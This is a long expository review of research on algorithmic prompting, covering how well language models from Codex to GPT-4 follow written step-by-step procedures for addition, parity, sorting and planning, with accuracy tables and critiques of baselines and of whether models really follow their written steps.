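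Jojic and colleagues also gave this task to GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, without their method. It got 49% right with one prompt and 69% with another that supplied program code for it to execute. The older model reached 93% with the iteration method, so changing the prompt improved accuracy more than changing the model in this test. With only 100 questions, chance could move the 93% by about five percentage points and the 69% by about nine, which is not enough to close the gap. But GPT-4 was not given a similarly detailed procedure, so the results give little indication of how it would perform with one.

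Jojic and colleagues call the algorithm in their prompt for logical deduction puzzles buggy, although it mostly works, and they stop its loop at the fourth iteration. This limit guarantees that a run ends, but not that its answer is right. The 76% accuracy is also hard to interpret, because a model that followed the faulty algorithm perfectly would still get some puzzles wrong. The other 24% reflects both flaws in the algorithm and the model's errors in following it, and accuracy alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

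Even so, 76% was a high score for its time. *FSLI* (2025), which presents a rule-based system for the same puzzles, reports GPT-4's accuracy as 93% with three objects, 65.6% with five and 57% with seven. The two studies used different set-ups, so the older model's ten-point lead over GPT-4 on five objects is only a rough comparison. The fall in accuracy from three objects to seven suggests that GPT-4 lacked a reliable procedure of its own.

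### Stating the loop in instructions

Zheng and colleagues asked whether a model needs the worked examples or the deletions. Their prompts describe the loop in numbered instructions, such as "If i ≤ 4, go to Step 1. Otherwise, proceed to Step 4", and label the branches of each decision. They contain no solved problem, but they do include the first line of working for the current problem. This line shows the format in which the work should continue, and without it the model might just rephrase the instructions.

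Several details serve the same purpose as the state lines in the bubble-sort prompt. The prompt for brackets lists each symbol with its position, so the model does not have to count along a list, which Codex had struggled to do in addition problems. It also replaces a limit such as n with its actual value. For comparing two numbers, Zheng and colleagues recommend having the model subtract one from the other and check the sign, which discourages guessing.

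The bracket task also shows how a loop can end early. The model keeps a stack, a list in which it adds and removes items at the same end. It puts each opening bracket on the stack and compares each closing bracket with the top item. In the string ( ] } ( the first closing bracket doesn't match, so the answer is already "Invalid" and the model should write "halt". The GPT-3.5 models in particular tended to carry on after finding such an error. Zheng and colleagues therefore made "halt" a stop word, which ends the output as soon as the model writes it.

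As the output grew longer and more repetitive, models would abbreviate it with an ellipsis or words such as "Repeat" and "Continue", and get the wrong answer. Zheng and colleagues banned these expressions because a skipped step leaves no written value for the next step to use.

With these prompts GPT-4 answered every question correctly on both of the tasks that Zheng and colleagues took from the earlier work:

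| Model and method | Matching brackets | Longest common subsequence |
|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002, iteration method | 96% | 93% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, instructions | 66% | 38% |
| text-davinci-003, instructions | 100% | 71% |
| GPT-4, instructions | 100% | 100% |

Worked examples and deletion were therefore unnecessary for GPT-4 on these short inputs. The two weaker models might have benefited from examples, since both did worse with instructions on the subsequence task than code-davinci-002 had done with the iteration method. But no model in the table was tested with both methods, so the difference could also be due to the models.

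Zheng and colleagues then tested GPT-4 on 26 textbook algorithms, with ten random inputs each, and it got all 260 right. Ten inputs are too few to establish accuracy on any one algorithm, since a model with a true accuracy of 75% would still get all ten right about once in 18 attempts. The 260 correct answers together are much stronger evidence, though the inputs were small, with nine or ten items for simple loops and often four or five for complicated ones. On bubble sort, GPT-3.5-Turbo sorted six of ten lists correctly and text-davinci-003 sorted seven.

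When Zheng and colleagues replaced the instructions with Python code for the same algorithms, GPT-4's average fell to 65.4%. They suggest that with code the model has to work out which line comes next, whereas the instructions state the next step. The instructions weren't better in every case, as GPT-3.5-Turbo sorted all ten lists correctly when given the code. Controlling the loop clearly also didn't help with hard arithmetic. Every model scored zero on four further algorithms that needed operations such as floating-point division and trigonometric functions. GPT-4 followed the steps but made up plausible numbers.

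Neither group's prompts include a separate check on the state before the next step uses it. In *PRIME*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) still have the model write out the full array after every sorting operation, but they add a verifier that checks the work against the task's rules and a coordinator that can send the run back to an earlier point. They report that average accuracy with open models rose from 26.8% to 93.8% across 86 algorithmic tasks. Checking alone doesn't account for the whole gain, because they also trained the system with reinforcement learning, but repeated verification contributed the most in their ablations.

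## Accuracy on longer inputs, compared with few-shot and chain-of-thought prompts

In their main tests, Zhou and colleagues used the Codex model code-davinci-002, without a verifier or other outside program to catch or prevent errors. They took one output per question and set the temperature to 0, so that the model always output its most probable token. The prompt, question and working together had to fit into 8,000 tokens.

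The researchers tested addition on 2,000 questions with answers of 2 to 19 digits, about 100 for each length. They describe accuracy with the algorithmic prompt as near perfect, while accuracy with the few-shot, chain-of-thought and instruction-only prompts fell as length increased. Their main accuracy figures are for the longest answers that would fit in the context window, except for parity, where they used 20 bits to match the longest lists that Anil and colleagues had reported.

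| Task | Longest example in the prompt | Length tested | Algorithmic prompt | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 5 digits | 19 digits | 90.5% | 9.5% (few-shot) |
| Subtraction | 5 digits | 14 digits | 65.6% | 16.7% (few-shot) |
| Multiplication | 6 digits | 7 digits | 79.7% | 5.5% (chain of thought) |
| Parity | 8 bits | 20 bits | 95.0% | 50.0% (guessing) |

Zhou and colleagues summarize these results as reducing errors by a factor of about 10 for parity, 9 for addition, 5 for multiplication and 2 for subtraction. Each factor is the baseline's error rate divided by the algorithmic prompt's: 50/5 = 10 for parity, 90.5/9.5 ≈ 9.5 for addition, 94.5/20.3 ≈ 4.7 for multiplication and 83.3/34.4 ≈ 2.4 for subtraction.

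Ratios of error rates are unstable when the lower rate is small. Each data point for parity comes from 100 lists, so the true error rate behind the measured 5% could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%, and the reduction anywhere from about 4 to 23 times. The differences in accuracy are much more reliable, because even the smallest is 45 percentage points, far more than chance could produce.

### How far each test went beyond its examples

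The four tests differ in how far they go beyond the length of their examples. The longest additions had almost four times as many digits as the longest example, but the multiplication test went only one digit further than its examples. The 79.7% accuracy on multiplication is therefore weak evidence of length generalization, although it is a large improvement on 5.5%.

The multiplication prompt also spells out less of the work. The schoolbook method multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, so the number of steps grows with the square of the length. To save space, Zhou and colleagues left the small products to Codex. They found that, without examples, its accuracy at multiplying a number by a single digit dropped steeply when the number had more than three digits. Their prompt therefore splits a long number into groups of at most three digits, and the model multiplies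 each group by one digit directly.

In 4321 × 25, for example, 4321 splits into 4 and 321. Multiplying each group by 2 and by 5 takes four products, where the schoolbook method takes eight. With their zeros restored, the products are 80,000, 6,420, 20,000 and 1,605, which add up to 108,025. Zhou and colleagues kept at least one of the two numbers below 1,000, so that only the other needed splitting. The examples in the prompt split a number only once, yet Codex could split longer numbers several times. They credit this to the prompt's description of the procedure in words. The final accuracy reflects both this procedure and the multiplication Codex could already do.

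Subtraction had the lowest accuracy of the four, and its procedure is longer. In 483 − 389, the first pass subtracts column by column and allows negative results, which gives 1, 0 and −6. A second pass then borrows from the left, which turns the −6 into 4, the 0 into 9 and the 1 into 0, leaving 94. A 14-digit subtraction can take 28 steps, compared with 19 for the longest addition. Zhou and colleagues also measured subtraction with a combined prompt that had to cover addition as well.

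For parity, the 50% baseline is equivalent to random guessing. Accuracy with both the few-shot and scratchpad-style prompts fell to that level by about five bits. With the algorithmic prompt, accuracy was still around 80% on lists of up to 30 bits. At that length, the error rate drops from 50% to about 20%, only a 2.5-fold reduction, so the tenfold figure depends on the choice of 20 bits.

An 80% score on a question with two possible answers also understates how often the model makes mistakes in its steps. If a run with a mistake ends on a random bit, it will still give the right answer half the time, so 80% accuracy would mean that about 40% of the runs had a mistake.

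### How strong the baselines were

The chain-of-thought prompt for addition was not a strong baseline. Its model-generated examples don't follow a consistent method. The first splits 367 into 300 and 67, while the third splits 7145 into 7000, 100 and 45.

The steps also don't get much easier. After the first split, the model must still work out 428 + 67, including the carry, in one step. In a 19-digit sum, the partial sums are also long, and a carry can run through many of their digits. A model could imitate these examples perfectly and still have to do most of the hard addition without writing it down. This is consistent with the results on long sums, where chain of thought did no better than the few-shot prompt, which gives bare answers and was the best baseline.

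Zhou and colleagues don't report testing a chain-of-thought prompt that explains column addition in ordinary prose. The closest prompt they tested was the detailed scratchpad, which solved some sums longer than its examples. Their "best available baseline" doesn't include it, so the headline figures measure the gain over the common prompts of 2022 rather than over the next-best prompt. They also adapted the algorithmic prompt to Codex, for instance by using commas and always taking the last digit of a list, but they don't describe similar work on the chain-of-thought prompt.

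The chain-of-thought results for parity come from Anil and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model with examples in the prompt. Both the model and the prompt differ in this comparison, so the difference in accuracy can't be attributed to the prompt alone.

Hand-written examples might not have helped, however. Petruzzellis, Testolin and Sperduti (2024), in *Benchmarking GPT-4 on Algorithmic Problems*, compared seven ways of prompting GPT-4 to simplify nested formulas. One task, ListOps, takes the minimum, the maximum or the last digit of the sum of lists inside other lists. The second is arithmetic in which every intermediate result keeps only its remainder after division by 100, and the third is simple algebra. They varied the depth of nesting and the number of items in each operation, and tested 900 formulas per task. Six of the seven methods gave these results:

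| GPT-4 prompt | ListOps | Arithmetic | Algebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 33% | 4% | 10% |
| Few-shot | 46% | 8% | 19% |
| Worked examples as equations | 48% | 14% | 24% |
| Worked examples explained in words | 58% | 29% | 25% |
| "Let's think step-by-step", no examples | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| The same phrase, most common of five answers | 79% | 58% | 52% |

GPT-4 did better when it reasoned in its own way about each formula than when it had worked examples to imitate, so a prompt writer's chain of thought is not automatically a stronger baseline than a generated one. But Codex did not have the same freedom in Zhou and colleagues' test, because the generated reasoning was included in the prompt as fixed examples. The comparison with chain of thought would have been fairer if it had included Codex's own reasoning on each new sum.

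On arithmetic, adding an explanation in words to the equations roughly doubled accuracy, from 14% to 29%, which also supports one part of the case for algorithmic prompts. Petruzzellis and colleagues cite algorithmic prompting among earlier methods but didn't test it, so we can't tell from their study whether a fully specified procedure would have beaten GPT-4's own. None of their methods solved the problems completely, and better prompting helped mainly on the simpler formulas.

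The algorithmic prompt is also much longer than the prompts it was compared with, but adding examples to the few-shot prompt until it was equally long did not improve accuracy on mixed additions and subtractions. By a rough count, this took well over a hundred examples.

This control matches the length of the prompts but not the length of the outputs. With the few-shot prompt, Codex had to answer at once, whereas with the algorithmic prompt it could write thousands of tokens first. Wei and colleagues' experiment with rows of dots suggests that extra tokens alone would not have helped, but it tested other models on word problems. The control does rule out the explanation that Codex only needed more examples of correct answers.

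### Longer than the examples, but not new to the model

The long sums had more digits than the prompt's examples, but Codex's training data probably included sums of that length. The few-shot prompt's 9.5% accuracy on 19-digit answers suggests that Codex could already solve some of them without being given a procedure. Zhou and colleagues' test therefore measures how well a prompt gets a pretrained model to apply a procedure to longer inputs, not whether a model can learn addition from three examples.

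The distinction matters because models do far worse on kinds of problems that were entirely absent from their training data. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch so that the researchers knew exactly what was in each model's training data. The models learned to apply two operations to strings of letters and write out the intermediate result. One operation moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. When test problems used the same combinations of operations as the training data, the models got the whole chain right every time. On a new combination of the same two operations, they got it right 0.01% of the time.

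Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning reproduces patterns from training and fails as test problems differ more from the training data. They also prove an upper bound on the error on new problems, which grows with the distance between the training and test data. The bound is of little use for length generalization. If every test input is longer than every training input, the two sets don't overlap and the bound is twice the largest possible error, so any result is consistent with it, including perfect accuracy.

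Another of their findings may explain why Codex could do so much better. Their models quickly learned to handle the unseen kind of problem when about 0.015% of the fine-tuning examples were of that kind. A model trained on a large part of the internet will have seen at least that much long addition, so it can use some of that earlier training when given a prompt. Zhou and colleagues' results are compatible with Zhao and colleagues' because the inputs in the two studies are new in different senses.

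Even if a model's training data left out long sums, its correct answers would not settle which rule it had learned. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) makes this point with an argument from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57. Their answers fit both ordinary addition and an operation called "quus", which gives the usual sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. By the same reasoning, a perfect record on 19-digit sums would also fit a rule that fails at 20 digits.

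This argument applies to people as well as models, and equally to every prompt, so it can't show that one prompt is better than another. Barman and colleagues also propose a more practical test based on how accuracy declines. A system that follows the rule should get worse gradually as it reaches the limits of its memory or precision, while one that depends on familiar lengths should fail soon after inputs exceed them. By this standard, the algorithmic prompt for parity did fairly well, with accuracy falling from 95% at 20 bits to about 80% at 30. Accuracy with the few-shot prompt had already fallen to chance before the lists were as long as the prompt's examples.

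### A cursor in place of written digits

Earlier in 2022, Qian, Wang and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Barbara, had also tried to get exact addition from a model by making the steps more detailed. In *Limitations of Language Models in Arithmetic and Symbolic Induction*, they gave GPT-3 four examples of up to five digits and tested it on sums of up to 30 digits. Coarse steps helped, finer steps helped more, and labels marking each digit's position helped further, but accuracy still fell as the numbers got longer. The finer steps state the carry in each column but, unlike Zhou and colleagues' prompt, don't include an equation for it.

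Qian and colleagues attributed part of the difficulty with longer inputs to locating the right digit. GPT-3 could copy random numbers of up to 80 digits almost perfectly, but could not reliably copy more than 30 repetitions of the same digit, because the last few digits don't show where to continue as they do in a random number. Even when GPT-3 could call a program to add two digits, accuracy fell on longer sums because the model still had to pick which digits to pass to the program.

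They then replaced the written digits with instructions for a cursor, a method they call a tutor. To add 11 and 25, the cursor starts at the right-hand end of the numbers, and the model writes:

```
lmov, end=F, add, lmov, end=F, add, lmov, end=T
```

Here "lmov" moves the cursor one place to the left, and "end" records whether the cursor has passed the last digit. "Add" calls a program that adds the two digits under the cursor and the carry, giving 1 + 5 = 6 and then 1 + 2 = 3. With 15 examples in this format, GPT-3 got every sum right at every length up to 30 digits. It also copied up to 80 repeated digits without error.

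This is better than Zhou and colleagues' 90.5% at 19 digits, but the model has much less to do. The program performs all the arithmetic, and the instructions for a 30-digit sum repeat the same three items until the end. The model never has to write a digit or choose between two. The tutor also uses five times as many examples as the algorithmic prompt for addition. The tutor's success supports Zhou and colleagues' decision to avoid looking up digits by position, since GPT-3 no longer had trouble with long sums once it didn't have to find the digits itself.

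### Specific procedures and general ones

Each of these prompts covers one narrow task, but a procedure would be more useful if it also worked on related problems. *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) examined how much accuracy falls as a prompt becomes more general. It used Blocksworld, a standard planning problem in which a model must rearrange blocks into given stacks, moving one at a time. An ordinary planning program solves all the test problems.

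Stechly and colleagues' prompts ranged from the phrase "let's think step by step" to complete procedures with worked examples. One procedure solves any Blocksworld problem by putting every block on the table and then building the required stacks. A narrower one applies only when all the blocks start on the table and the goal is a single stack. To build C on B on A, for instance, the model puts B on A and then C on B. Stechly and colleagues call all of these chains of thought, but the two procedures are more like an algorithmic prompt than the loose reasoning in Zhou and colleagues' baseline.

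They tested the prompts on 261 problems of the easy kind, with all the blocks on the table and one stack to build (percentages rounded):

| Prompt | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 19% | 10% | 4% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 21% | 10% | 5% |
| Few-shot, with stacking problems | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Examples that justify each move | 15% | 5% | 7% |
| Procedure for any Blocksworld problem | 37% | 37% | 51% |
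| Procedure for a single stack | 41% | 25% | 59% |

In Stechly and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 scored 51% with the general procedure and 59% with the narrow one, each with a margin of error of about six points. Claude 3 Opus did better with the general procedure. These results don't quite support their statement that only the most specific prompt came anywhere near the best result. The clearest difference is between the two complete procedures and the other prompts, which fits Zhou and colleagues' claim that a model needs the actual steps of an algorithm.

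Their other experiment gives stronger evidence of a trade-off. They tested each prompt on the whole range of problems it could in principle solve, and found a meaningful improvement only for the prompts with the narrowest ranges. A procedure that is correct for every Blocksworld problem did not make the models reliable on all of them, perhaps because taking down existing stacks adds steps and gives the models more to keep track of.

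With every prompt, accuracy fell drastically as the stacks grew. The examples had stacks of two or three blocks, while the test problems had between 3 and 20. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the models matched patterns and did not learn a general procedure from the examples. Such a broad conclusion is hard to reconcile with Codex's results on addition, where it handled answers almost four times as long as those in its examples. A more explicit stacking prompt might have worked better, as the more detailed scratchpad did for addition.

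Stechly and colleagues also asked GPT-4-Turbo to simplify nested expressions in which every operation involves single digits and has a single-digit result. The model got all 118 such operations right when they tested each one separately. But with worked examples it solved only 50% of the full expressions, and accuracy fell as the number of steps rose. They argue that the model must have failed to learn the procedure, because no single operation was causing errors.

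That inference doesn't account for two other things a model must do to simplify a long expression, which are to find the next pair of numbers and to copy the rest of the expression correctly. Stechly and colleagues' test of the 118 operations involved neither step, and errors in them could add up even with perfect arithmetic. Telling the model that every intermediate result was a single digit also raised its accuracy with worked examples from 50% to 69%.

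### Tests on newer models

No study published by October 2026 appears to repeat Zhou and colleagues' full comparison on current models. Several cover parts of it, and their results suggest that baseline accuracy has risen considerably since Codex.

The change is clearest for parity. Stechly and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo the coin-flip puzzle with Wei and colleagues' original chain-of-thought examples. It made no mistakes on puzzles with up to four steps, and its accuracy first fell below 90% at 31 steps. Codex, with a prompt written for parity, scored about 80% at 30 bits. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because the puzzle names the person behind each flip, which may make it easier to keep track of position than in a list of zeros and ones. Still, accuracy with an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt was clearly no longer near chance.

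Models still make errors in long addition when they have to answer directly. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) reports a test in which models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, added two numbers of 1 to 100 digits and had to write only the sum. There were 100 sums at each length. Most models made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. Misaligned digits and mistakes with carries accounted for more than half of each model's errors. Writing out the columns and carries should prevent these mistakes, but the study didn't test this.

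Barman and colleagues come closest to testing that question. They gave Qwen3 models the same sums and either asked for a direct answer, asked for a chain of thought, or supplied a recursive rule for addition. The sums had 5 to 35 digits, and the models' built-in reasoning was off. The rule helped the 32-billion-parameter model from 20 digits upwards but mostly didn't help the other models. The benefit was much less uniform than Zhou and colleagues found, although a recursive rule is not the same as their worked examples, and a fair replication would need both.

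Two other papers from January 2026 are less relevant to the original comparison. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) had three reasoning models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1) add numbers by a prescribed procedure on lists of digits. Accuracy fell smoothly with length, but they were studying the shape of that decline and included no few-shot baseline. In *Large Language Models*, Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026) illustrate a step-by-step prompt for multiplication on six pairs of numbers, which is too few to measure an effect.

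The evidence that an algorithmic prompt greatly outperforms ordinary prompts on long inputs still comes mainly from one model from 2022. Newer models are more accurate with ordinary prompts, which leaves less room for improvement on short inputs. They can still improve on long inputs, at least when they have to answer without reasoning.

### What the prompts cost

Zhou and colleagues' gains required much longer prompts. In the few-shot prompt, the question 128 + 367 and its answer take about 20 characters. The chain-of-thought version takes a little over 100, and the algorithmic version nearly 1,000. Three algorithmic examples seem to be enough for addition, since adding more didn't raise accuracy.

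The output grows faster than the length of the numbers being added. To add two 19-digit numbers, the model copies 570 digits, including repeated copies of the partial answer. For two 38-digit numbers it would copy 2,223, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the copying. A context window larger than Codex's has room for longer sums, but the user still pays for every token and waits for the model to write it.

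The prompt also takes work to write. Someone has to choose an algorithm and work through examples without mistakes, including the special cases. Zhou and colleagues describe writing the prompt for mixed addition and subtraction as "non-trivial", and they got the best results only after including every combination of positive and negative numbers. Stechly and colleagues see this work as the main drawback, because a prompt that works on one narrow class of problems has to be rewritten for the next. A short program could print the worked examples, but that program would already solve the problem exactly.

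Raju and Netrapalli also say their tasks have little direct practical interest, because language models can easily write code for them. In the addition test reported in *AI-rithmetic*, the only system whose accuracy didn't drop significantly on longer numbers was Gemini 2.5 Pro with the ability to run code. Zhou and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that a calculator doesn't help with "soft algorithms", procedures that need some flexibility in how a step applies to a particular case. A written procedure may be most worthwhile there, but their accuracy on addition, subtraction, multiplication and parity can't confirm this, because those tasks need no such flexibility.

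## Whether the model follows the steps it is given

High accuracy on long sums doesn't prove that Codex followed the procedure in the prompt. It might have copied only the careful layout of the worked examples and found each digit, or the whole answer, some other way. To check, Zhou and colleagues compared the steps Codex wrote with its final answers, and measured how its accuracy changed when they put deliberate errors in the prompt.

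### Correct answers and correct steps

Codex never got an addition right when any of its intermediate steps was wrong. This is evidence that it relied on the steps, because a model that got its answer some other way could make a mistake in a step and still answer correctly. Runs with no mistakes are consistent with either explanation.

The percentages in Zhou and colleagues' error analysis imply that Codex got about 78 of some 2,000 additions wrong, so at most 78 runs contained a wrong step. Suppose all 78 did, and that Codex also had a separate way of adding that worked one time in ten, which is roughly its few-shot accuracy on the longest sums. The chance that this method would have given the right answer in none of the 78 runs is about 1 in 3,700. So Codex probably had no such method, or didn't use it once it had started writing out the steps.

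However, the format makes some of this agreement between steps and answers likely. At the end of a run, Codex copies its answer from the list A, which it has built one digit at a time, so a wrong digit stays in the answer unless the model repairs it. The agreement shows that Codex copied the list without repairing it, but not how it produced each digit.

In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) distinguish two standards of faithfulness. The weaker standard requires only that the written steps and the answer be correct and consistent with each other, while the stronger one requires the answer to change when someone changes a step.

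To apply the stronger standard to 628 + 795, one could stop the run after the first column, change C[2]=1 to C[2]=0 and let the model continue. If it uses the written carry, it will go on with 2+9+0=11 and finish with 1413; otherwise it will still finish with 1423. Zhou and colleagues don't report an experiment of this kind. They changed the examples in the prompt but not the model's own run.

### Errors planted in the prompt

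The planted errors were all in the equations that add up a column. In 128 + 367, for instance, 8+7+0=15 became 8+6+0=15, but the total of 15, the digit 5, the carry of 1 and the final answer did not change. Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy fell slightly when a minority of the steps in the prompt had errors, and to nearly 0% when every step did.

They reasoned that if Codex took only the layout from the prompt and filled in the sums from its pretraining, false equations in the examples would do little harm, because it would still write 8+7+0=15 wherever that sum came up. The fall to nearly zero rules out this explanation. It also shows how strongly the prompt affected Codex, which did better when the prompt contained only questions and answers.

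Zhou and colleagues contrast their result with two other papers from 2022. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min and colleagues found that few-shot prompts didn't need to pair questions with the right answers on the 12 language tasks they studied. In *Text and Patterns*, Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh found that wrong patterns in chain-of-thought examples made little difference. In those cases the examples apparently prompted the model to do a task it could already do, and their content mattered much less.

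The contrast is suggestive, but it isn't a controlled comparison, because the tasks differed and so did the part of the prompt that the researchers changed to include errors. A wrong answer in a few-shot prompt affects one line, and the model doesn't have to build on it, whereas a false column equation is a template that the model must fill in for every column, using each result in the next step. Testing whether the style of prompt makes the difference would also require putting wrong answers in a few-shot prompt for addition.

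Given the prompt with only a few errors, Codex seems to have used the correct form of the equation consistently. If it had reproduced errors as often as they appeared in the prompt, even a modest share would have made most long sums wrong. With an error in one step out of five, for example, a ten-column sum would come out right only about 11% of the time. Codex may have followed the majority of the examples, or it may have distinguished true equations from false ones. A prompt with false equations in most steps and true ones in a few would help to separate these explanations.

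### What the fall to zero leaves open

Zhou and colleagues conclude from the planted errors that the model follows the algorithm as the prompt specifies it. But they scored the answers against the true sums, so, as with the misleading keywords, a low score doesn't show how Codex reached its wrong answers.

It is hard even to say what following the altered prompt would mean. In the equations for 128 + 367, the planted digit is one too low, but the total is still correct. At least three rules fit that pattern, and they give different answers to 628 + 795:

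| Rule the model might take from the false equations | First column | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Write the second digit one too low, but give the true total | 8+4+0=13 | 1423 |
| Write the second digit one too low, then add correctly | 8+4+0=12 | 1312 |
| Write both digits correctly, then make the total one too high | 8+5+0=14 | 1534 |

The first rule reproduces the prompt's pattern exactly and gives the true sum, so a model that imitated these examples perfectly would have scored 100%. Codex scored nearly zero, which means it did something else.

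If most of Codex's answers were like 1312, that would be good evidence of faithfulness, because it would mean that Codex had copied the mistake into its equation and then worked out the total from the digits it had just written. Answers like 1534 would mean that it had learned to add one too many, and answers with no pattern would mean that the false equations had confused it. Zhou and colleagues don't say which wrong sums Codex gave, so their experiment shows that the content of the examples matters but not how Codex used it.

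### Scoring answers against an unfamiliar rule

A better test would give the model a consistent but unfamiliar rule and count an answer as correct only if it follows that rule. Addition in another number base works well. In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8, and a column carries when its total reaches nine. To add 25 and 37 in base 9, we start with 5 + 7, which is twelve, or one nine and three left over, so we write 3 and carry 1. The next column is 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, and the answer is 63. A model that reverts to ordinary addition will answer 62.

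*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested four models on 1,000 two-digit additions in each of five bases. When asked to think step by step, GPT-4 got 98.2% right in base 10 and 38.6% in base 9. In base 9, GPT-3.5 got 9.8% right, an early version of Claude got 0.9% and Google's PaLM 2 got 0.6%.

A model might fail at base-9 addition because it doesn't understand what base 9 is. To check this, Wu and colleagues also asked models for the number that comes after a given one (in base 9, 30 follows 28). GPT-4 got 90% of these questions right, so misunderstanding the base can explain only a small part of its addition errors. Claude got fewer than half right, which makes its low addition score harder to interpret.

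Wu and colleagues note that the bases differ in difficulty, since base 11 has an extra digit and sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average. But these differences are too small to explain a gap of 60 percentage points. The results across bases also suggest that familiarity matters, since all four models did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10 but rare.

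GPT-4's results in base 8 are especially interesting for anyone writing a prompt. It got 82.3% right when it answered directly, but only 60.2% when it had to reason step by step. Wu and colleagues suggest that models may have memorized some answers without being able to work them out, so that spelling out the working leads to more mistakes. Then they put worked examples in the prompt:

| Worked examples in the prompt | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
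|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2% | 38.6% | 98.2% | 56.5% | 74.0% |
| 1 | 97.3% | 48.1% | 99.7% | 25.7% | 49.1% |
| 4 | 99.4% | 79.7% | 99.9% | 68.4% | 70.6% |
| 16 | 99.9% | 88.4% | 99.9% | 86.9% | 88.7% |

One example fixed most of the errors in base 8. In base 9, 16 examples reduced the gap with base 10 from about 60 points to about 12. A single example lowered accuracy in bases 11 and 16, possibly because these bases use letters as digits. GPT-4 could therefore take an unfamiliar procedure from a prompt and apply it most of the time, which accuracy in base 10 could not have shown. But it followed the unfamiliar rule less reliably than the familiar one, and more than one in ten of its answers in base 9 were still wrong, even though the sums had only two columns.

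GPT-4's accuracy without worked examples fell more in bases 9 and 16 than in base 10 as the numbers got longer. Between two-digit and four-digit numbers, it fell from 98.2% to 83.4% in base 10, from 38.6% to 14.6% in base 9, and from 74.0% to 9.1% in base 16.

Wu and colleagues found a similar drop when they described "ThonPy", a language identical to Python except that it counts list items from 1 instead of 0, and asked models to work out what short programs would produce. GPT-4 got 73.5% right in Python and 24.8% in ThonPy, though it answered 90.9% of simple questions about the new rule correctly. A program specifies every step, so these errors didn't come from vague instructions. GPT-4 could apply the new rule in isolation but often failed to apply it within a longer procedure.

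The worked examples in this study were chains of thought, and Wu and colleagues didn't try an algorithmic prompt. They doubt that any prompt would close the gap completely but say they can't rule it out. Zhou and colleagues' addition format would be easy to adapt for such a test, since only the 10 in its two formulas has to change to 9. For the first column of 25 + 37, the prompt would contain 5+7+0=12, 12%9=3 and (12-3)/9=1. Each calculation is ordinary arithmetic, and only the rule that connects them is new. If a model then answered 63 rather than 62, and did the same with much longer numbers, that would be strong evidence that it was following the prompt.

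The line 1+1=0 in the parity prompt is a small test of this sort. A random list of 20 bits has about ten ones, and every second one requires that line, so a typical run needs it about five times. Codex got 95% of these lists right, which it could hardly have done if it had kept falling back on 1+1=2. This is better evidence that Codex followed the prompt than the planted errors are, because the score measures how often its answers obeyed the unusual rule. But the test is easy, because Codex only had to repeat lines from the prompt, whereas in base 9 a model has to apply the rule to new digits.

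### What happens inside a single step

A written procedure specifies which steps to take but not how to do the smallest ones. The addition prompt, for example, doesn't specify how the model should add 8 and 7. People who recall this sum from memory are still doing long addition. Similarly, a language model could follow every written step but produce each result by a process very unlike a school method.

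In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for that process inside four open models, mainly the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. They used bare questions such as "226 - 68 =", in which each number is a single token. They ran the model on one question and replaced the activity of a single part of the network with its activity on another question, such as "21 + 17 =". They considered the part important if this made the right answer much less likely or the other question's answer much more likely. The parts they identified accounted for 96% of the model's performance on such questions.

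A few attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier tokens, copy the two numbers and the operation to the position of the equals sign. Other layers, in roughly the second half of the network, then build up the answer at that position. About 200 neurons in each of these layers, or 1.5% of the total, are enough to get the sums right.

Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. One of them is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it makes every answer in that range slightly more likely. Others respond when one of the numbers falls within a certain range. For 226 - 68, many such neurons each add a little support for 158, and together they make it the most likely answer. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to such a pattern. They call these rules a "bag of heuristics" rather than an algorithm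 because the rules work in no particular order. They also distinguish this from memorizing the answer to each problem separately.

We can't infer from these findings how a model behaves with an algorithmic prompt. Nikankin and colleagues left worked examples out of their questions to find only the parts of the model that do arithmetic, and they studied sums that the model answers in one step. They didn't study how a model picks the right digits from its own long working, or whether it reads the carry it has just written.

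Their results suggest that the question of whether a model follows an algorithm should be asked separately about what happens between steps and within them. Between steps, the model can follow the algorithm by using the written text, which holds the remaining digits, the carry and the answer so far. Within a step, the model may rely on a collection of rough rules, which is harmless if the step is small enough. When two numbers are added, each column has two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, so there are only 200 possible cases, and a model can get all of them right without a general method. An algorithmic prompt works partly by breaking a problem that has too many cases for such rules into steps that each have very few.

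Bigger steps are riskier. With the multiplication prompt, Codex produces results such as 8 × 367 = 2936 directly, without writing out how it got them. A reader can check the product but can't tell from the text what caused an error. Likewise, any claim of faithfulness based on written steps can cover only the steps the model writes.

### How a model learns to skip a written step

The remaining possibility is that a model writes a step and then doesn't use it. Wang and colleagues studied how this habit can develop by training small networks from scratch on arithmetic with one intermediate step. Each example has a question, a step and an answer, such as:

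```
2 × 9 - 19 → 18 - 19 → 96
```

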